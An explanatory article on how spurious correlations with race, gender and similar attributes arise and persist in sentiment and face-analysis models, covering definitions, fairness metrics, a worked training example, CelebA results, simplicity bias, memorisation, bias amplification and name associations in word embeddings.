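# Spurious correlations with sensitive attributes in sentiment analysis and face analysis, and why the bias persists

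## What these systems do and what makes a correlation spurious

Sentiment analysis automatically rates the opinion or feeling that a text expresses. Companies use it to sort reviews and survey answers, and they use closely related models to flag abusive comments. Face analysis finds faces in images, then describes them or compares them with other faces. It is used in phone cameras, border gates, advertising screens and police searches.

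Sentiment analysis and face analysis systems can both produce worse results for some groups of people than for others. The groups may differ in a sensitive attribute, which is a characteristic such as race, gender, age, religion or disability on which people should not be treated worse. For example, a sentiment model may lower its score for a sentence when only a name in it changes, and a face detector may miss more faces in one group than in another. A measured difference in scores or error rates between groups is called a disparity. Some disparities come from a spurious correlation, which is a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but is not part of what the label means, and so fails on other data. Others come from too little data or poor photographs, and these need different fixes.

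### Sentiment models

A sentiment model takes text and returns a label such as "positive", a number, or both. The number often ranges from −1 to 1, or from 0 to 1 when it is the estimated probability that the text is positive.

The oldest design uses a list of words, each with a score. "Excellent" might carry +3 and "awful" −3. The program looks up each word of the text, adds or averages the scores, and applies a few rules, such as reversing the sign of a word's score when the word follows "not". A personal name affects the result only if it is on the list, as "Joy" and "Grace" may well be.

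A trained sentiment classifier learns from texts that developers collect and annotators mark as positive or negative. The model represents each word by a list of numbers, called an embedding, and combines the embeddings into a score. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until the scores fit the labels well on average. Names have embeddings too, so any name can change the score.

A prompted language model can rate sentiment without being trained specifically for that task. The user gives it a text and an instruction, such as to rate a review from 1 to 5, and takes the rating from the reply. What counts as "positive" depends on the wording of the instruction and on the associations the model learned from its general training text.

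### The face-analysis chain

Face analysis begins with detection, which locates the faces in an image, usually by drawing a box around each. Two tasks can follow. Face attribute classification assigns each face a label such as gender, age or expression. Face matching compares the face with one other image, or searches a database for the same person. It turns each face into an embedding, measures how similar two embeddings are, and reports a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold. *WIDER-FAIR* (Moussi, Ronval and colleagues, 2026), which presents a set of photographs with demographic labels for testing detectors, describes detection as a prerequisite for both tasks.

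*Fairness through Feedback* (Quaresmini and Zanotti, 2025) breaks automatic gender recognition into four steps: the system detects and crops the face, standardizes its size, alignment and lighting, extracts features from it, and classifies the result. The later steps all work on the crop, so they can't make up for a face the detector missed. Published accuracy figures can leave out these misses by counting only detected faces. For example, if a detector finds 90 of 100 faces and a classifier labels 95% of those 90 correctly, such an evaluation gives 95% accuracy, but the system as a whole has labeled only 85.5% of the faces correctly.

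### When a correlation is spurious

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that results from chance or a third variable, without a causal link between the two variables. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of the moon, whose phase affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so the two are correlated although neither affects the other. Because that correlation is stable, a model could predict tides from brightness quite well. Machine-learning researchers therefore tend to use the term differently. Of the 287 papers Bell and Wang sampled, only 12 relied on a causal definition. More often, papers called a correlation spurious because it fails to generalise to new data (126 papers), is irrelevant to the task (104), is harmful (80), or is not one that a human would use (53).

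The definition given at the start joins relevance to generalisation, and it has an exact form. Let *y* be the label. Let *x*<sub>core</sub> stand for the features of the input that belong to the label's meaning or that the labelled condition itself produces, and let *a* be some other feature. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, call a dataset unbiased if

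$$P(y \mid x_{\text{core}}, a) = P(y \mid x_{\text{core}}).$$

Put in words, once the core features are known, *a* adds nothing to the prediction. Bayes' rule shows how far a dataset departs from this:

$$\frac{P(y \mid x_{\text{core}}, a)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{core}})} = \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})}.$$

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call a correlation spurious when the right-hand ratio is far above 1 in the training data but equals 1 in the test data. A model that has learned the training ratio is then too confident of *y* on test examples where *a* is present.

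Whether a correlation is spurious depends on which features are included in *x*<sub>core</sub>, and that can't be determined from the data alone. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the example of a program that sorts photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds spend more time on water, so the correlation between a watery background and the label exists in the world as well as in the sample. It is spurious because the task is to classify the bird. If the task were to classify the habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one. Other spurious correlations arise only from how the data were collected, for instance if one photographer signs all the waterbird pictures.

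The strength of a correlation does not determine whether it is spurious. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, require that the spurious attribute occur with more than one label, so that it cannot predict the label reliably. *Navigating Shortcuts* argues instead that even a perfect correlation can be spurious. This seems right, because the background would not be part of the bird even if every waterbird in the sample sat on water. A spurious correlation in the data causes no harm until a model relies on it. Models often do, because training them to minimize average error leads them to use any feature that helps predict the label.

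A name in a sentence is the clearest of the three cases. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, point out that a review calling Spielberg's new film brilliant stays positive if his name is replaced with any other director's. They define two probabilities for a feature. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature were replaced. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to a text with a different label would produce the label in question. For sentiment, the film title "Titanic" scores zero on both. The word "not" has high necessity and low sufficiency, so a good model has to use it, but never by itself. A name can still affect the sentiment, as "Titanic" does in a review that says another film is just as good.

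*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses a toy model to show how a word that doesn't affect sentiment can come to predict it. Half the reviews are about pizza and half are about sushi, and a number α between −1 and 1 sets how much the reviewers prefer pizza. The share of positive reviews is (1 + α)/2 for pizza and (1 − α)/2 for sushi. When α is 0.6, 80% of pizza reviews and 20% of sushi reviews are positive, although swapping the two words in a sentence would not change its sentiment. Another group of reviewers may have a negative α, which reverses the correlation, so a model that learned it from the first group will make errors, whereas "amazing" means the same thing in both groups. Eisenstein writes that a film review's sentiment should be "invariant to (though not independent of)" the film's actors.

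**Hair length and gender.** Whether this correlation is spurious depends on what the gender label records. Quaresmini and Zanotti separate sex, gender and gender expression, and treat gender as a matter of self-identification that nobody can read from a face. If the label records self-identified gender, the correlation is spurious by the definition, because hair length reflects only custom and the link fails for short-haired women, for long-haired men, and wherever fashions differ.

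Many datasets instead record the gender that an onlooker perceives. Onlookers rely partly on hair, so hair is arguably relevant to this label. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) generated synthetic faces that varied in hair length, skin tone and gender while other traits stayed roughly constant. They asked people what gender they perceived and compared the answers with the output of two gender classifiers. The classifiers made more errors on faces perceived as female when the hair was shorter, but hair length hardly mattered for male faces. The classifiers apparently relied on hair more than the people whose judgement they were meant to reproduce, and that excess reliance is spurious even when the label records perceived gender.

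If the label "happy" means "has a happy expression", a smile is part of its meaning, so the question of a spurious correlation does not arise. If the label means "feels happy", a smile is weaker evidence. People smile more often than chance would predict when they are happy, but the paper *Faking It Isn’t Making It* calls the relationship "weak and variable". People also smile to hide negative feelings. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* cites a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, covering six emotions including happiness. The expected expression appeared in about 22% of emotional episodes, and its correlation with the measured emotion averaged 0.31. Those figures pool all six emotions, so the link for happiness alone may be stronger.

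A smile is a noisy core feature for detecting happiness, because happiness does cause some smiles. When a model equates smiling with happiness, the problem is mostly the label, which names a feeling that a photograph can't fully show. The correlation becomes partly spurious when it is stronger in the dataset than in life, for example when the "happy" pictures show actors told to smile.

A smile is a spurious cue when the label is gender, because nothing in the meaning of "female" involves being cheerful. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested gender classifiers on computer-generated faces. On images from one generator, the classifier InsightFace classified 84.8% of "happy" female faces as female, but only 28.5% of "unhappy" ones. This comparison does not isolate the smile, since requesting an unhappy woman may change more in the picture than the mouth.

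### Correlations that reflect real base rates

Some correlations with a group are true. For example, most nurses are women. Minority groups attract a great deal of online abuse, so in a representative sample of comments the word "gay" occurs more often in toxic ones. Bell and Wang call this correlation non-spurious for that reason. In medicine, a disease may be more common in one group for biological reasons. *No Fair Lunch* (2023), a study of bias in medical imaging, argues that ordinary training is appropriate where such a difference is fair, and that a model should sometimes use the sensitive information. On this view, preventing a model from using a true correlation makes its predictions worse.

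The objection holds for some tasks but not others, depending on whether they meet the exact condition above. A base rate is useful when the input leaves the answer open. For example, a blurred scan may be compatible with two diagnoses, and the frequency of each disease in the patient's group then helps decide between them. A sentence's own words usually determine its label, so the base rate isn't needed. A comment whose author mentions being gay and loving a song is not abusive, however many other comments containing the word "gay" are. For this task, the correlation between identity term and toxicity therefore counts as spurious, even though it is real, stable and not an accident of sampling.

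A base rate in a dataset may also differ from the base rate in the world. Jones and Glocker distinguish three ways group information can come to predict a label: the groups differ in how often the condition occurs, annotators label them by different standards, or the condition looks different in them. Only someone who knows the field can judge which of these applies and whether it is fair, because opposed causal accounts can fit the same data equally well. Even a correlation that passes all these tests may be one that a decision-maker ought not to use. An employer who screens out women because most past engineers were men does wrong whether or not the statistic is accurate. This is a moral and legal objection to how an attribute is used, and it is better not to express it by calling the correlation "spurious".

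### Four sources of disparity

A model can use the sensitive attribute itself as a cue. In text, the cue is an identity term, such as "Muslim" or a typically Black American first name. In images, a model can infer the attribute and then use it. For example, in CelebA, a widely used collection of celebrity photographs, 95% of the images of blond people show women, and Bell and Wang note that models trained to recognise hair colour tend to infer gender and use it.

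A model can also use a proxy, a feature that carries information about the attribute without naming it, such as dialect in text or hair length in photographs. Proxies are hard to exclude because images contain so much information about the people in them. Jones and Glocker trained classifiers to predict patients' sex from chest X-rays. Given one image of each sex, the classifiers ranked the pair correctly about 98% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 64% for retinal photographs in one dataset.

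A model also makes more errors on a group with few training examples, even if no feature misleads it, because it has little data from which to learn what the core features look like in that group. Yang and colleagues treat this as a separate condition, in which one value of the attribute is much rarer than another among otherwise similar training examples. They also include the extreme case in which a group is missing from the training data. In WIDER-FAIR, for example, about 71% of the 16,256 images are labeled White.

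Poor input is the remaining source. An underexposed, blurred or partly hidden face gives any system less information, and if such images are more common for one group, that group's error rate rises. Moussi and colleagues discarded every image with an extremely blurred or hidden face, or with a face that filled less than 0.15% of the picture, because they did not know how these problems were distributed across the groups.

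An error comes from a spurious correlation in the strict sense only when the model uses the sensitive attribute, or a proxy for it, as a cue. When training data is scarce or the input is poor, the model may rely on the right features but misread them. These problems often occur together but need different remedies. Adding photographs of a group helps if the model had too few examples. It does not correct a misleading cue if the new photographs contain the same correlation, and it cannot restore detail that a dark image never captured.

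### How to measure a disparity

For text the most direct measure comes from a swapped-identity test. Let *s*(*t*) be a sentence with the identity term *t* in it, and *f* the model's score. The score difference is

$$\Delta = f(s(t)) - f(s(t')).$$

If a model gives a sentence a score of 0.62 with one name and 0.55 with another, the difference Δ is 0.07. Over many sentences, the mean of Δ shows whether one term generally gets worse scores, while the mean of its absolute value shows how much the term affects the score. The mean of Δ can be near zero because large differences in opposite directions cancel. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) calls a predictor "counterfactually invariant" if every such difference is zero, and gives the example of swapping "tasty Mexican food" for "tasty Indian food".

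For detection the usual measure is recall by group. A predicted box counts as a hit if it overlaps the true box sufficiently, where overlap means the area that the two boxes share divided by the total area that they cover together. With TP<sub>g</sub> for the number of faces found in group *g* and *n*<sub>g</sub> for the number present,

$$\text{Recall}_g = \frac{TP_g}{n_g}.$$

Moussi and colleagues summarise the spread across groups by the standard deviation of these recalls.

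Classification and matching need two error rates. Let FP, TN, FN and TP be the counts of false positives, true negatives, false negatives and true positives within group *g*. Then

$$FPR_g = \frac{FP_g}{FP_g + TN_g}, \qquad FNR_g = \frac{FN_g}{FN_g + TP_g} = 1 - \text{Recall}_g.$$

In matching, a false positive links images of two different people, and a false negative fails to link two images of the same person. For database searches, the counterpart of FPR<sub>g</sub> is the false positive identification rate, which is the share of searches that return a candidate when the person searched for is in group *g* but not in the database. Raising the threshold lowers false positives and increases false negatives, and the same threshold can produce different rates in different groups. Equalising one measure across groups can widen the gap in another.

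Worst-group accuracy condenses the picture into one number:

$$WGA = \min_g \frac{\text{correct predictions in } g}{n_g}.$$

The groups are often combinations of attribute and label, such as blond men, because a spurious cue predicts the wrong label in groups like these. Average accuracy can almost entirely hide poor performance on such a group. If a model is right on 98% of 950 majority examples and 60% of 50 minority examples, its average accuracy is 96.1% and its worst-group accuracy is 60%. The minority figure is also less certain, since with 50 examples its 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way.

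## How training turns a correlation into a decision rule

Developers train most classifiers by average-error training, known in the research literature as empirical risk minimisation. A loss function *ℓ* measures the model's error on each example. It is small when the model gives the right label with confidence and large when it gives the wrong one. Training searches for the parameters *θ* that make the mean loss over all *n* examples as small as possible:

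$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta}\;\frac{\ell_1(\theta) + \ell_2(\theta) + \dots + \ell_n(\theta)}{n},$$

where $\ell_i(\theta)$ is the loss on example *i*. The formula does not mention groups, but it does weight them. Sorting the same sum by group gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n}\,\bar{\ell}_g,$$

where $\bar{\ell}_g$ is the mean loss within group *g*. Each group counts in proportion to its size. If a group makes up 1% of the data, a change that worsens its loss by 50 points still lowers the total, provided it improves the other 99% by slightly more than half a point.

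### A worked example

An invented dataset has 1,000 examples, each labeled positive or negative and each from a person in group A or group B. There are 475 positive examples from A, 475 negative from B, 25 negative from A and 25 positive from B. The model has two cues, the person's group and a real cue that reflects what the label means. The real cue points to the right label 92% of the time in each of the four combinations of group and label.

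Log-odds measure the strength of a cue. They are the natural logarithm of how many times more often the cue occurs with one label than with the other. Membership of A occurs in 475 of the 500 positive examples and 25 of the 500 negative ones, so its log-odds are ln(475/25) = ln(19) = 2.94. The real cue's log-odds are ln(0.92/0.08) = ln(11.5) = 2.44. The two cues are independent once the label is known, so the best prediction adds their log-odds.

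When the cues agree, their total is 5.39, and the model assigns a probability of 99.5% to the label they suggest. When they disagree, the group cue outweighs the real cue by 0.50, and the model assigns a probability of 62% to the label that the group suggests. The model therefore always predicts the label that the group suggests, and the real cue affects only its confidence.

| Cell | Examples | Correct when the model follows the group | Correct when it follows the real cue |
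|---|---|---|---|
| A, positive | 475 | 475 | 437 |
| B, negative | 475 | 475 | 437 |
| A, negative | 25 | 0 | 23 |
| B, positive | 25 | 0 | 23 |
| All | 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 920 (92%) |

The group and the real cue predict different labels for 122 examples. The group predicts the correct label for 76 of them, all in the large cells, and the real cue does so for the other 46, all in the small cells. If the model follows the group instead of the real cue, it therefore classifies 30 more examples correctly overall, but its accuracy in the small cells falls from 92% to 0%. Moving the threshold restores accuracy in only one of these cells. If the model reported "positive" only when its predicted probability was above 70%, accuracy on A's negative examples would return to 92%, but accuracy on B's positive examples would stay at 0%.

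Groups A and B have 500 members each, so equal representation does not prevent the problem, which depends on the balance of groups within each label. With 250 examples in each combination of group and label, the group's log-odds would be ln(1) = 0, and the model would use only the real cue and reach 92% accuracy in all four combinations.

A test set drawn from the same source would not reveal the failure, because the group rule is three percentage points better on that data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related result for regression models. It finds a trade-off between reliance on the spurious feature and test loss, so relying on the feature can improve performance on data like the training data.

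If the real cue is instead right 97% of the time, its log-odds are ln(0.97/0.03) = 3.48, which exceeds the group cue's 2.94. The model then follows the real cue whenever the two disagree, and its accuracy is 97% in every cell. This switch happens once the real cue's accuracy exceeds 95%, the share of examples in which the group matches the label. The harm is therefore greatest where the real cue is weak, as in a blurred photograph or an ambiguous sentence.

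### Blond hair in CelebA

CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of celebrities, each with 40 yes-or-no labels. Researchers often use it to study spurious correlations by training a model to recognise blond hair and comparing the results for men and women. The dataset's "Male" label records how annotators saw the person. *ExMap* (2024), which presents a method for protecting groups that nobody has labeled, lists the cell sizes:

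| Cell | Training images | Share of training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 44.0% | 9,767 |
| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 41.1% | 7,535 |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,480 |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 0.9% | 180 |

Unlike the invented data, CelebA has only one very small cell, blond men. There are about 3 non-blond women for every blond woman, but 48 non-blond men for every blond man. The evidence from the hair has to outweigh these odds. If that evidence were a single yes-or-no cue, equally reliable for everyone, a model that ignored gender would call someone blond only if the cue were right more than 85% of the time. For a model that used gender, the threshold would be 76% for women and 98% for men.

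Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, measured the result by training ResNet50, a standard image network, on CelebA in the ordinary way. Average test accuracy was 94.8%, but accuracy for the worst group, blond men, was 41.1%. The test set has only 180 blond men, so their accuracy has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, which is small beside the 54-point gap. Training methods that protect the worst group have since become a research field, and CelebA is a common benchmark for them.

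Low accuracy on blond men does not prove that the model uses gender. The model may have seen too few blond men, or their hair may be harder to see because it is shorter. Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, therefore examined which parts of the image affect the output. They used attention maps, which are heat maps of the regions with the most influence on a prediction. After scaling each map so that its values sum to 1, they compared two maps by

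$$\frac{\sum_{ij} M_{ij}\,M'_{ij}}{\sum_{ij}\left(\frac{M_{ij}+M'_{ij}}{2}\right)^2},$$

which is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps that do not overlap.

They first checked the measure on photographs of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto water or land backgrounds. As they raised the share of birds on the matching background from 50% to 100%, the overlap between the attention map and the bird fell from 0.72 to 0.42, and worst-group accuracy fell from 81% to 21%. The correlation clearly caused the reliance on the background here, since they varied it directly.

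In CelebA, they compared the map for each attribute with the map for "Male". Blond hair and wavy hair are about equally correlated with that label (0.34 and 0.37, where 1 is a perfect correlation), but the overlap was 0.72 for blond hair and 0.65 for wavy hair, with the main difference around the eyes. They then retrained the models on samples in which the correlation between hair and gender was weaker or stronger, keeping the number of images constant. The overlap for wavy hair shrank as the correlation weakened, but the overlap for blond hair did not change.

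Serianni and colleagues conclude that some unlabeled feature may connect blond hair with gender in these photographs. If so, the counts of blond men and women do not explain all of the model's reliance on gendered features, and balancing those counts may not remove that reliance.

This evidence is only suggestive, because attention maps show where in an image a model finds its information but not what that information is. For instance, the map for eyeglasses overlapped with the gender map by 0.86, although the two labels are only weakly correlated (0.26). Both tasks use the area around the eyes. When the researchers trained a gender classifier only on faces with glasses, its map moved to the mouth.

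### Simple features come first

In the worked example, training favors the more accurate cue. Neural networks depart from this rule because they tend to learn simple features before complicated ones, which is called simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested this on artificial data in which one simple feature and several complicated ones could each predict the label. A feature counted as simpler if a classifier using it alone needed fewer straight boundaries to separate the labels. Scrambling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Scrambling all the complicated features made no difference, and adding more of them did not reduce the networks' reliance on the simple one.

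LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, explain mathematically how this happens in a two-layer network. Every input in their data is +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two inputs differ, so that *y* = −*x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>. Neither input predicts the label alone, so the network has to learn the combination, which is the real feature. The spurious feature is a third input that matches the label in all but a small share *λ* of the examples. Because the real feature always matches the label, the arithmetic of the worked example implies that the network should rely on it instead of the spurious one.

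During training it loses, for two reasons:

- **A head start.** The spurious input is correlated with the label on its own, so the first updates already increase its weight, which then grows exponentially. The real feature also grows, but from a much smaller start.
- **Suppression.** Each example's influence on an update is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Once the spurious feature classifies the majority confidently, those examples have little influence left, and the real feature almost stops growing.

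LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if the exceptions are rare enough, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the exceptions as the number of inputs grows. This happens even when the data would be enough to learn the real feature if the spurious one were absent.

The outcome is less bleak when the exceptions make up a fixed share of the data. In simulations with 100 inputs, the network eventually learned the real feature if that share was large enough, though it also retained the spurious one in separate neurons. A simplified analysis of a single neuron shows how long this takes. The spurious feature stops growing when its log-odds reach ln((1 − *λ*)/*λ*). For 5% exceptions this is 2.94, the same as for the group cue in the worked example. The real feature then grows at the rate

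$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

The rate is 0.28 when 5% of examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are, so the model takes about three times as long to learn the real feature in the second case. If training stops early, the model may never learn it.

These proofs concern a small network and artificial inputs. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) finds the same order of learning in a different simplified model and supports it with experiments on deeper networks. Neither result shows that gender is a simpler feature than hair colour in a photograph, so for CelebA, simplicity bias is a plausible but undemonstrated contributor.

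Models can be slow to learn from rare groups even without an obvious spurious cue. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a minority contributes little to the total loss, the best parameters for all the data are very close to the best parameters for the majority alone. Training tends to move towards the majority solution first, and the remaining short distance can take a long time because the updates there are tiny.

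They measured the delay on census data, using a task of predicting income in which high-income women made up 3% of the training examples. Reaching 90% accuracy on these women took about five times as many passes through the data as reaching 90% accuracy overall. In an image experiment with one rare class, the extra training ranged from 145% for the largest network to 450% for the smallest. These figures mostly describe accuracy on the training examples, which may not carry over to new ones.

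Balancing the data does not always remove the effect of simplicity bias. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that performance gaps between groups can widen even in balanced data with no obvious shortcut, because one group's examples are harder for the model to learn than another's.

### Large models memorise the exceptions

A large network can fit almost every training example without learning the real feature. It can follow the group rule for most examples and memorise the exceptions from details specific to those photographs. Sagawa and colleagues trained a model on CelebA in the ordinary way, and it correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training images for every combination of hair colour and gender. On new images, its accuracy for blond men, the worst group, was only 41.1%. When they limited the size of the model's parameters so that it could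 no longer fit every training image, accuracy for blond men was low even on the training images (40.4%), and was 37.8% on the test images.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) propose in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* that training favours whichever solution leaves the fewest examples to memorise. In the worked example, a model that follows the group has to memorise the 50 exceptions. A model that follows the real cue, which is right 92% of the time, has to memorise the 80 examples on which that cue is wrong, so the group rule leaves less to memorise. If the real cue were right 97% of the time, it would leave only 30 examples to memorise, fewer than the group rule.

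To test the effect of size, they trained networks of different widths on CelebA. When trained to minimize average error, larger networks had lower average error, down to 4.6%, but the error on the worst group, blond men, was above 50% at every width.

Increasing network size did more harm when the researchers weighted the training objective so that every cell counted equally. The smallest network then had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while networks large enough to fit all the training data had errors above 60%. A small network cannot memorise the exceptions, so the new weights force it to learn a rule that works for them. A large network can memorise them, which brings their loss close to zero, so giving that loss extra weight changes little.

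Simulations support this explanation. With 90% of examples in the majority and a spurious feature much less noisy than the real one, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, compared with about 55% for very large models. Increasing model size no longer raised this error when the researchers balanced the groups or replaced the spurious feature with noise. They acknowledge that the spurious feature in real images may be simpler than the real one, rather than less noisy as the simulations assume. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces the memorisation to a small share of a network's neurons and attributes the poor test accuracy on minority examples to that memorisation.

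### Predictions more skewed than the data

A model may also exaggerate a correlation, which researchers call bias amplification. In the worked example, 95% of group A has a positive label in the data, but the model predicts "positive" for 100% of the group. This can happen even when the model's probabilities match the data perfectly, because a threshold turns every probability above it into a "positive" prediction.

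Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, measured amplification in two image-recognition tasks. For an activity or object *o* and a gender *g*, they defined the bias score as

$$b(o,g) = \frac{c(o,g)}{\sum_{g'} c(o,g')},$$

where *c* counts how often the two occur together. Amplification is the increase in this score from the training labels to the model's predictions, averaged over the pairs that were already skewed. In a dataset of everyday activities, men were the cooks in 33% of the training images that showed cooking, but in only 16% of the model's predictions. The mean amplification was 0.050 over 212 activities, and it was larger (0.072) for those with a strong initial skew. For 66 kinds of object in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, it was 0.036.

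Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, reanalysed the COCO predictions and found that the measure combines different problems. It can count the overall number of men as a correlation. COCO has about 2.5 times as many men as women, so men appear in 56% of the pictures with an oven, even though ovens are less common in pictures of men than in pictures of women.

The measure also doesn't show the direction of the error. The share of men in pictures with a keyboard rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the predictions because the model labeled too many people near keyboards as men. Predicting too many keyboards in pictures of men can't explain the rise, since the model predicted them too rarely there (0.20% instead of 0.32%).

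To separate the directions, Wang and Russakovsky condition on the true value of one variable. The effect of a sensitive attribute *A* on the prediction of a task label *T* is

$$\Delta_{A \to T} = P(\hat{T}=1 \mid A=a) - P(T=1 \mid A=a),$$

with the sign reversed for pairs that are negatively correlated in the data. Swapping *A* and *T* gives the effect of the task on the predicted attribute. When they covered the people in COCO images with masks, the first effect fell from about zero to slightly below it, while the second rose from 0.027 to 0.049. With less of the person visible, the model relied more on the surrounding objects to guess gender.

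The threshold accounted for nearly all of the amplification in COCO, by Zhao and colleagues' measure. The model predicted "man" for 75.6% of the images, when the true figure was 71.2%. Adjusting the threshold so that the predicted share matched the true share reduced the measured amplification on the test set from 0.040 to 0.001 without retraining. The model may still have used gender as a cue, since errors in opposite directions can cancel in the average.

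Wang and Russakovsky also trained classifiers on CelebA to recognise big noses and youth, and examined how gender affected the predictions. Amplification varied so much between training runs that five runs were not enough to tell whether one network design was fairer than another. But changing the ratio of majority to minority examples had a clear effect.

Image generators can also amplify bias, but thresholds cannot explain it because generators draw samples instead of choosing a label. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) trained generators on images of the digits 6 and 9 in unequal proportions. The shallowest model nearly reproduced those proportions, while deeper ones exaggerated the imbalance. On CelebA, where 58% of the training images showed women, a deeper generator produced a larger share of women. The paper attributes the effect to the more abstract features that deeper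 networks use, not to their number of parameters.

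## How names and identity words pick up a sentiment

As in the examples so far, skewed labels can make a text model react to a cue, in this case a name. But a name can also carry a sentiment before the model is trained on any labels, because word embeddings already reflect how the name is used in the text they were trained on.

### Words that keep similar company

GloVe, a method from 2014 whose ready-made embeddings became a common ingredient of text classifiers, starts by counting which words occur within a ten-word window of each other. It then compresses the counts into a few hundred numbers per word. Two words get similar numbers if they have similar neighbours, even if they never occur together. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings,

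$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

An invented example with only two neighbouring words, "party" and "court", shows how a feeling can reach a name indirectly:

| Word | Times near "party" | Times near "court" |
|---|---|---|
| delightful | 9 | 1 |
| dreadful | 2 | 8 |
| First name | 6 | 4 |
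| Second name | 4 | 6 |

The first name has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with "delightful" and 0.74 with "dreadful", a difference of 0.15. The second name has similarities of 0.64 and 0.94, a difference of −0.30, so it is closer to the unpleasant word. This can happen even if neither name ever appeared beside "delightful" or "dreadful" and no writer expressed an opinion about anyone with either name.

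Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, turned this difference into a test. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people sort words into paired categories. Let *A* be a set of pleasant words and *B* a set of unpleasant ones. The association of a word *w* is

$$s(w)=\operatorname*{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname*{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b).$$

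For two equally large sets of names, *X* and *Y*, the effect size is

$$d=\frac{\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in X}s(x)-\operatorname*{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y)}{\operatorname*{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}s(w)}.$$

The effect size can't exceed 2, and it reaches 2 only when all the names within each set have the same association and the two sets differ.

In GloVe embeddings built from 840 billion words of web text, flower names were closer to pleasant words than insect names were, with an effect size of 1.50. The same test compared 32 typically European American first names with 32 typically African American ones, using 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words. The European American names were more closely associated with the pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.41. Fewer than one in 100 million random splits of the names into two equal sets should give a difference as large.

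The unpleasant words "jail" and "poverty" can't account for most of the association, although news about crime or deprivation might place a name near them without any hostility towards the people who bear it. Caliskan and colleagues ran a second comparison, using 16 names per group from a study of hiring discrimination. The effect size was 1.50 with the original word lists and 1.28 with a shorter set. An earlier draft by Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) prints both sets, and the shorter one contains neither "jail" nor "poverty", only general words such as "awful" and "nasty". *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) also found European American names more pleasant when it used much larger word lists, but found no clear difference between male and female names.

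The effect size is relative, so even with a value of 1.41, African American names could be closer to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones, as could the names they are compared with. Bryson (2017) makes a similar point about the human test, which compares two pairings at once and can't show how people feel about one category alone.

The same embeddings also contain accurate information. Across 50 occupation words, the strength of association with female terms had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in those occupations in the United States. GloVe cannot separate such facts from prejudices because it derives both from the same word co-occurrence counts.

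### From embeddings to a sentiment score

An association between names and pleasant words matters in practice only if a classifier picks it up. Robyn Speer, who worked on ConceptNet, a database of word meanings, showed how easily this happens in the project's July 2017 tutorial, *How to make a racist AI without really trying*. The tutorial builds a sentiment model from standard parts and takes the easiest option at every step.

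The first part was a set of GloVe embeddings for about 1.9 million words. The second was a public list of positive and negative English words that the researchers Hu and Liu had published in 2004. Speer looked up the embedding of each listed word, set aside a tenth of the words for testing, and trained a simple classifier on the rest. For a word with embedding *e*, a classifier of this kind computes

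$$\text{score}(e)=\beta\cdot e+c,$$

where training chooses the weights *β* and the constant *c*. The score is the log-odds that the word is positive. On the words set aside, the classifier was right 95% of the time. To score a sentence, Speer averaged the scores of its words.

| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| This example is pretty cool | 3.89 |
| This example is okay | 2.80 |
| Meh, this example sucks | −1.18 |
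| Let's go get Italian food | 2.04 |
| Let's go get Chinese food | 1.41 |
| Let's go get Mexican food | 0.39 |
| My name is Emily | 2.23 |
| My name is Heather | 1.40 |
| My name is Yvette | 0.98 |
| My name is Shaniqua | −0.47 |

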